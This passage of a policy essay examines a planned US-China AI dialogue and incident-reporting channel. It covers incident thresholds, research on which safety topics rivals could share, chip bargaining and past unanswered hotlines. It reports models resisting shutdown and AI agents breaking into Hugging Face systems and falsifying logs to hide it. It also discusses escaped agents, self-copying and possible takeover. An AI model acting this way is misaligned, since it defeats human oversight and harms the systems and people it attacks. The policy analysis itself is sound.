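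The official accounts of the September summit, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ by only a few words. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", and China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026". Neither account contains a promise to test, limit or disclose anything.

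Officials disagreed more about where the talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xinhua reported that the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun wanted the United Nations to have the central role, but also presented the talks as a way to build "strategic stability" between the two countries. The dialogue can survive this disagreement if it only exchanges information, but probably not if it tries to write rules.

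In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the American aims were to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to compare testing methods and discuss how to keep human judgment in command. He also said that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi reached the unwritten understanding on military decisions when they met in Shenzhen nine days later, but no session of the dialogue took place there. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the governments had set the next session for 27 November.

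The September texts do not define an incident. Stan reported that before the summit the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Bessent later spoke of "serious" incidents. These descriptions could cover different events. If a model rewrote its shutdown script in a laboratory, the incident might be serious without threatening national security. An agent's theft of one company's customer list might fit neither description.

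Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested thresholds for reporting an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. OpenAI's models had done this at Hugging Face, where nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If Hugging Face's servers had been in China, Washington would have had to report the attack under Triolo's threshold but might not have under Chan's.

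Bessent said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent's rule works for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it is less clear how it would apply to a model with open weights. If a criminal in a third country altered one of Alibaba's published models and used it to attack an American bank, Beijing might not know, and could reasonably say that the model was no longer Chinese.

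Governments also can't share information about incidents they don't know about. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. China has part of this already, since companies there must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. In the United States, state laws give companies days to report most incidents, and the reports go to state offices instead of the federal government. Bessent's staff could therefore learn of an attack by hundreds of AI agents long after it ended.

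A government has the strongest reason to call when the damage has already reached the other country. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese investigators would probably trace them to American servers and might conclude that the US government had attacked. A prompt explanation would be an easy way for Washington to avoid retaliation, whether or not it trusted Beijing. If an AI escaped but harmed nobody abroad, the government would have much less reason to call, because calling would reveal a weakness and perhaps the existence of a secret model.

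Either side could abuse the channel by passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents fall into two groups, accidents during research and deliberate attacks, and a short message would not prove which had happened. The warning would still help the victim if it explained how to shut the agents out.

### Topics that rivals could share

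Bucknall and colleagues asked in 2025 which kinds of technical safety work rival states could do together. They judged each kind by four risks: the work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. The table shows how they judged four areas, which they did not rank any more finely.

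| Area | Example | A danger they saw | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Confirming how much computing a training run used | A hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state bending the standard to suit its companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner using it to build stronger models | More challenging |
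| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Testing techniques that also improve the model | More challenging |

Protocols did well because they mostly record what both sides already know. The new channel lacks a definition of an incident, so writing one is among the safest things the two governments could work on. Verification research did well because confirming a known fact about a model seldom improves the model. The researchers suggested developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that a backdoor would be harder to hide.

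Tests of dangerous abilities are more awkward to share. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use may be useful outside testing. Telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A good test of hacking ability also lets anyone developing a hacking model measure their progress. Yet Sheehan thinks ways of testing for dangerous abilities would be among the most valuable things to share, and Bessent has put testing on the agenda.

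The two countries could narrow the disagreement by choosing which tests to discuss. A test for help with biological weapons needs questions that only weapons experts could write, and those questions may be secret. A test of whether a model resists being switched off needs no such knowledge. Chinese and American institutions have both described models that resisted, so each could explain how it detected this without revealing anything about weapons. Bucknall and colleagues also saw less risk in sharing the software that runs tests than in sharing the tests. If even this seemed too risky, Sheehan would limit the talks to general approaches. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so a topic could be safe to share and still be of little use.

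Saad Siddiqui, one of these researchers, also worked with a different group on *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find out what the countries already agreed on. The documents included laws, standards, government plans, company papers and reports on new models. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed. Two of the authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion.

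They found strong agreement on four subjects. Both countries worried about unreliable systems and about users not knowing how a system reaches its results, and both wanted to use AI itself for safety and to consult companies and experts. Agreement was moderate on dangerous abilities, cybersecurity, bias, testing, outside audits and model registration. It was weak on privacy, legal liability, limits on chips or data, and the disclosure of information. The weak agreement on disclosure is a problem for a dialogue meant to exchange information.

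The strong agreement is not very impressive, because hardly any government would defend unreliable AI. The moderate category includes some large differences. A Chinese think tank that tested models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals classed it as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 order instead addressed how much more AI would help a weapon maker than an internet search would. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard and deleted the reference from a later one.

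The comparison is also old for this field, since the researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and the American passages rely heavily on Biden's order, which Trump has revoked. TC260 has since written at length about models that evade control, so the Chinese side has probably moved towards the American texts while Washington was abandoning some of them. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, whose meetings give it an interest in finding common ground. He and his colleagues acknowledge that a shared concern is not necessarily useful to discuss.

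They recommend dividing the subjects among three groups. Governments would discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security and how to keep strong models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would handle the safety of ordinary products. Scholars and former officials would use unofficial talks, known as Track II, to discuss newer ideas, such as registering models above a computing threshold.

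Such unofficial talks have sometimes been ahead of governments. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing named "red lines" that no AI should cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators. Six months later, TC260 mentioned AI that copies itself in its first framework. Some Chinese scientists had already raised the concern at home by then, though this doesn't prove that the scientists at the meeting persuaded the committee.

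### Chips in return for safety

American critics expect China to offer safety measures only if Washington loosens its export controls. Having trade negotiators run the AI talks makes this more likely. After the May summit, scholars at Fudan University predicted that the talks would "advance pragmatically around export controls and model governance". Beijing also needs relief from the controls. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* said China had to stop the "spiral" of new American controls, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week.

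Sheehan thinks the United States should refuse any such bargain and walk away if chips are all that Chinese officials want to discuss. He argues that a government can't make AI safe as a half-hearted concession, because the problem keeps changing and needs people who want to solve it. This is persuasive about research but less so about simple duties, such as reporting an incident within a day, which a reluctant government could carry out in return for something it wanted.

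The objection that a commitment might bind only one side is much weaker for steps that serve a country's own interest. China has reason to keep its models under control whether or not it gets Nvidia's chips, and Washington loses nothing by refusing to offer them in exchange. China's published account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026), though Xi may have raised them in private.

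Refusing to discuss chips has a drawback, though. Much of the Chinese fear concerns the terms on which the two countries compete, and export controls are the terms that hurt China most. In a dialogue that excludes them, Beijing could learn a lot about American safety testing but not whether it will ever be allowed to catch up. Linking the AI talks to trade is also risky. If the trade truce collapses in January, Beijing could suspend the AI talks in retaliation, because the same officials run both. It cut off military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

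### Unanswered hotlines

China has often declined to answer when the United States called in a crisis. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in what Washington called a mistake. Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for a week, although a direct line between the two presidents had opened the year before. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for one. Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that hotlines to China had rung for hours in an empty room.

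These cases show that Beijing sometimes uses silence to express anger, or stays silent until its leaders have agreed on what to say. A warning about an AI incident can be useful even without a reply. An engineer who reads that escaped agents are attacking hospitals from a list of addresses can simply block them. A written message would therefore be safer than a telephone call, and the channel should go to technical staff who can act before the politicians have met. Sisson thought that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident involving nuclear command, and in that case Beijing's silence would again be a problem.

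Routine use also helps. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have warned each other before launching long-range missiles, and when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving these warnings. China warned the United States before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A monthly message on the AI channel, even an empty one, would show each side that the channel worked and that someone was reading. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods but would last only if the two sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged.

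### Missing companies and lost time

The official dialogue is between governments, but companies build the models and would be the first to notice an escape. OpenAI and Alibaba could warn each other faster than their governments could. But American companies have little wish to exchange technical details with Chinese firms that the FBI has accused of copying their models, and their lawyers might worry about export rules. The governments could at least discuss what companies owe the public. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese publication Caixin on 24 November that the dialogue should next consider what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could then impose those duties under its own law without the other's signature.

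Modest steps could also make an agreement harder to reach. In the toy example, the fear of an accident took one point from every outcome in which anyone raced, which cut the confidence needed for a deal from 67% to 50%. If better testing halved that danger, each side would get 1.5 points from an open race instead of 1, but the confidence needed for a deal would rise to 57% because racing would be less frightening. A government should test its models whether or not it thinks a deal is possible, but one that hopes for an agreement shouldn't expect safer racing alone to produce a treaty.

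The slow pace of the talks is the greater worry. Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva meeting and the next official session on AI, and in that time AI agents went from struggling with simple office tasks to breaking into other companies' systems. Amodei thought in September that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet might be 6 to 12 months away. If he is anywhere near right, a dialogue that meets every two months and has not yet defined an incident won't do much to prevent such a takeover.

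Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, VOA reported. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought that, for now, each side could realistically aim to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel might prove insufficient and says that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly, which they could do only if they had something ready to adopt. Verification tools take years to build and test, and Bucknall and colleagues put them among the safer subjects for joint work, so the two governments could start on them now without agreeing on what they would eventually verify.
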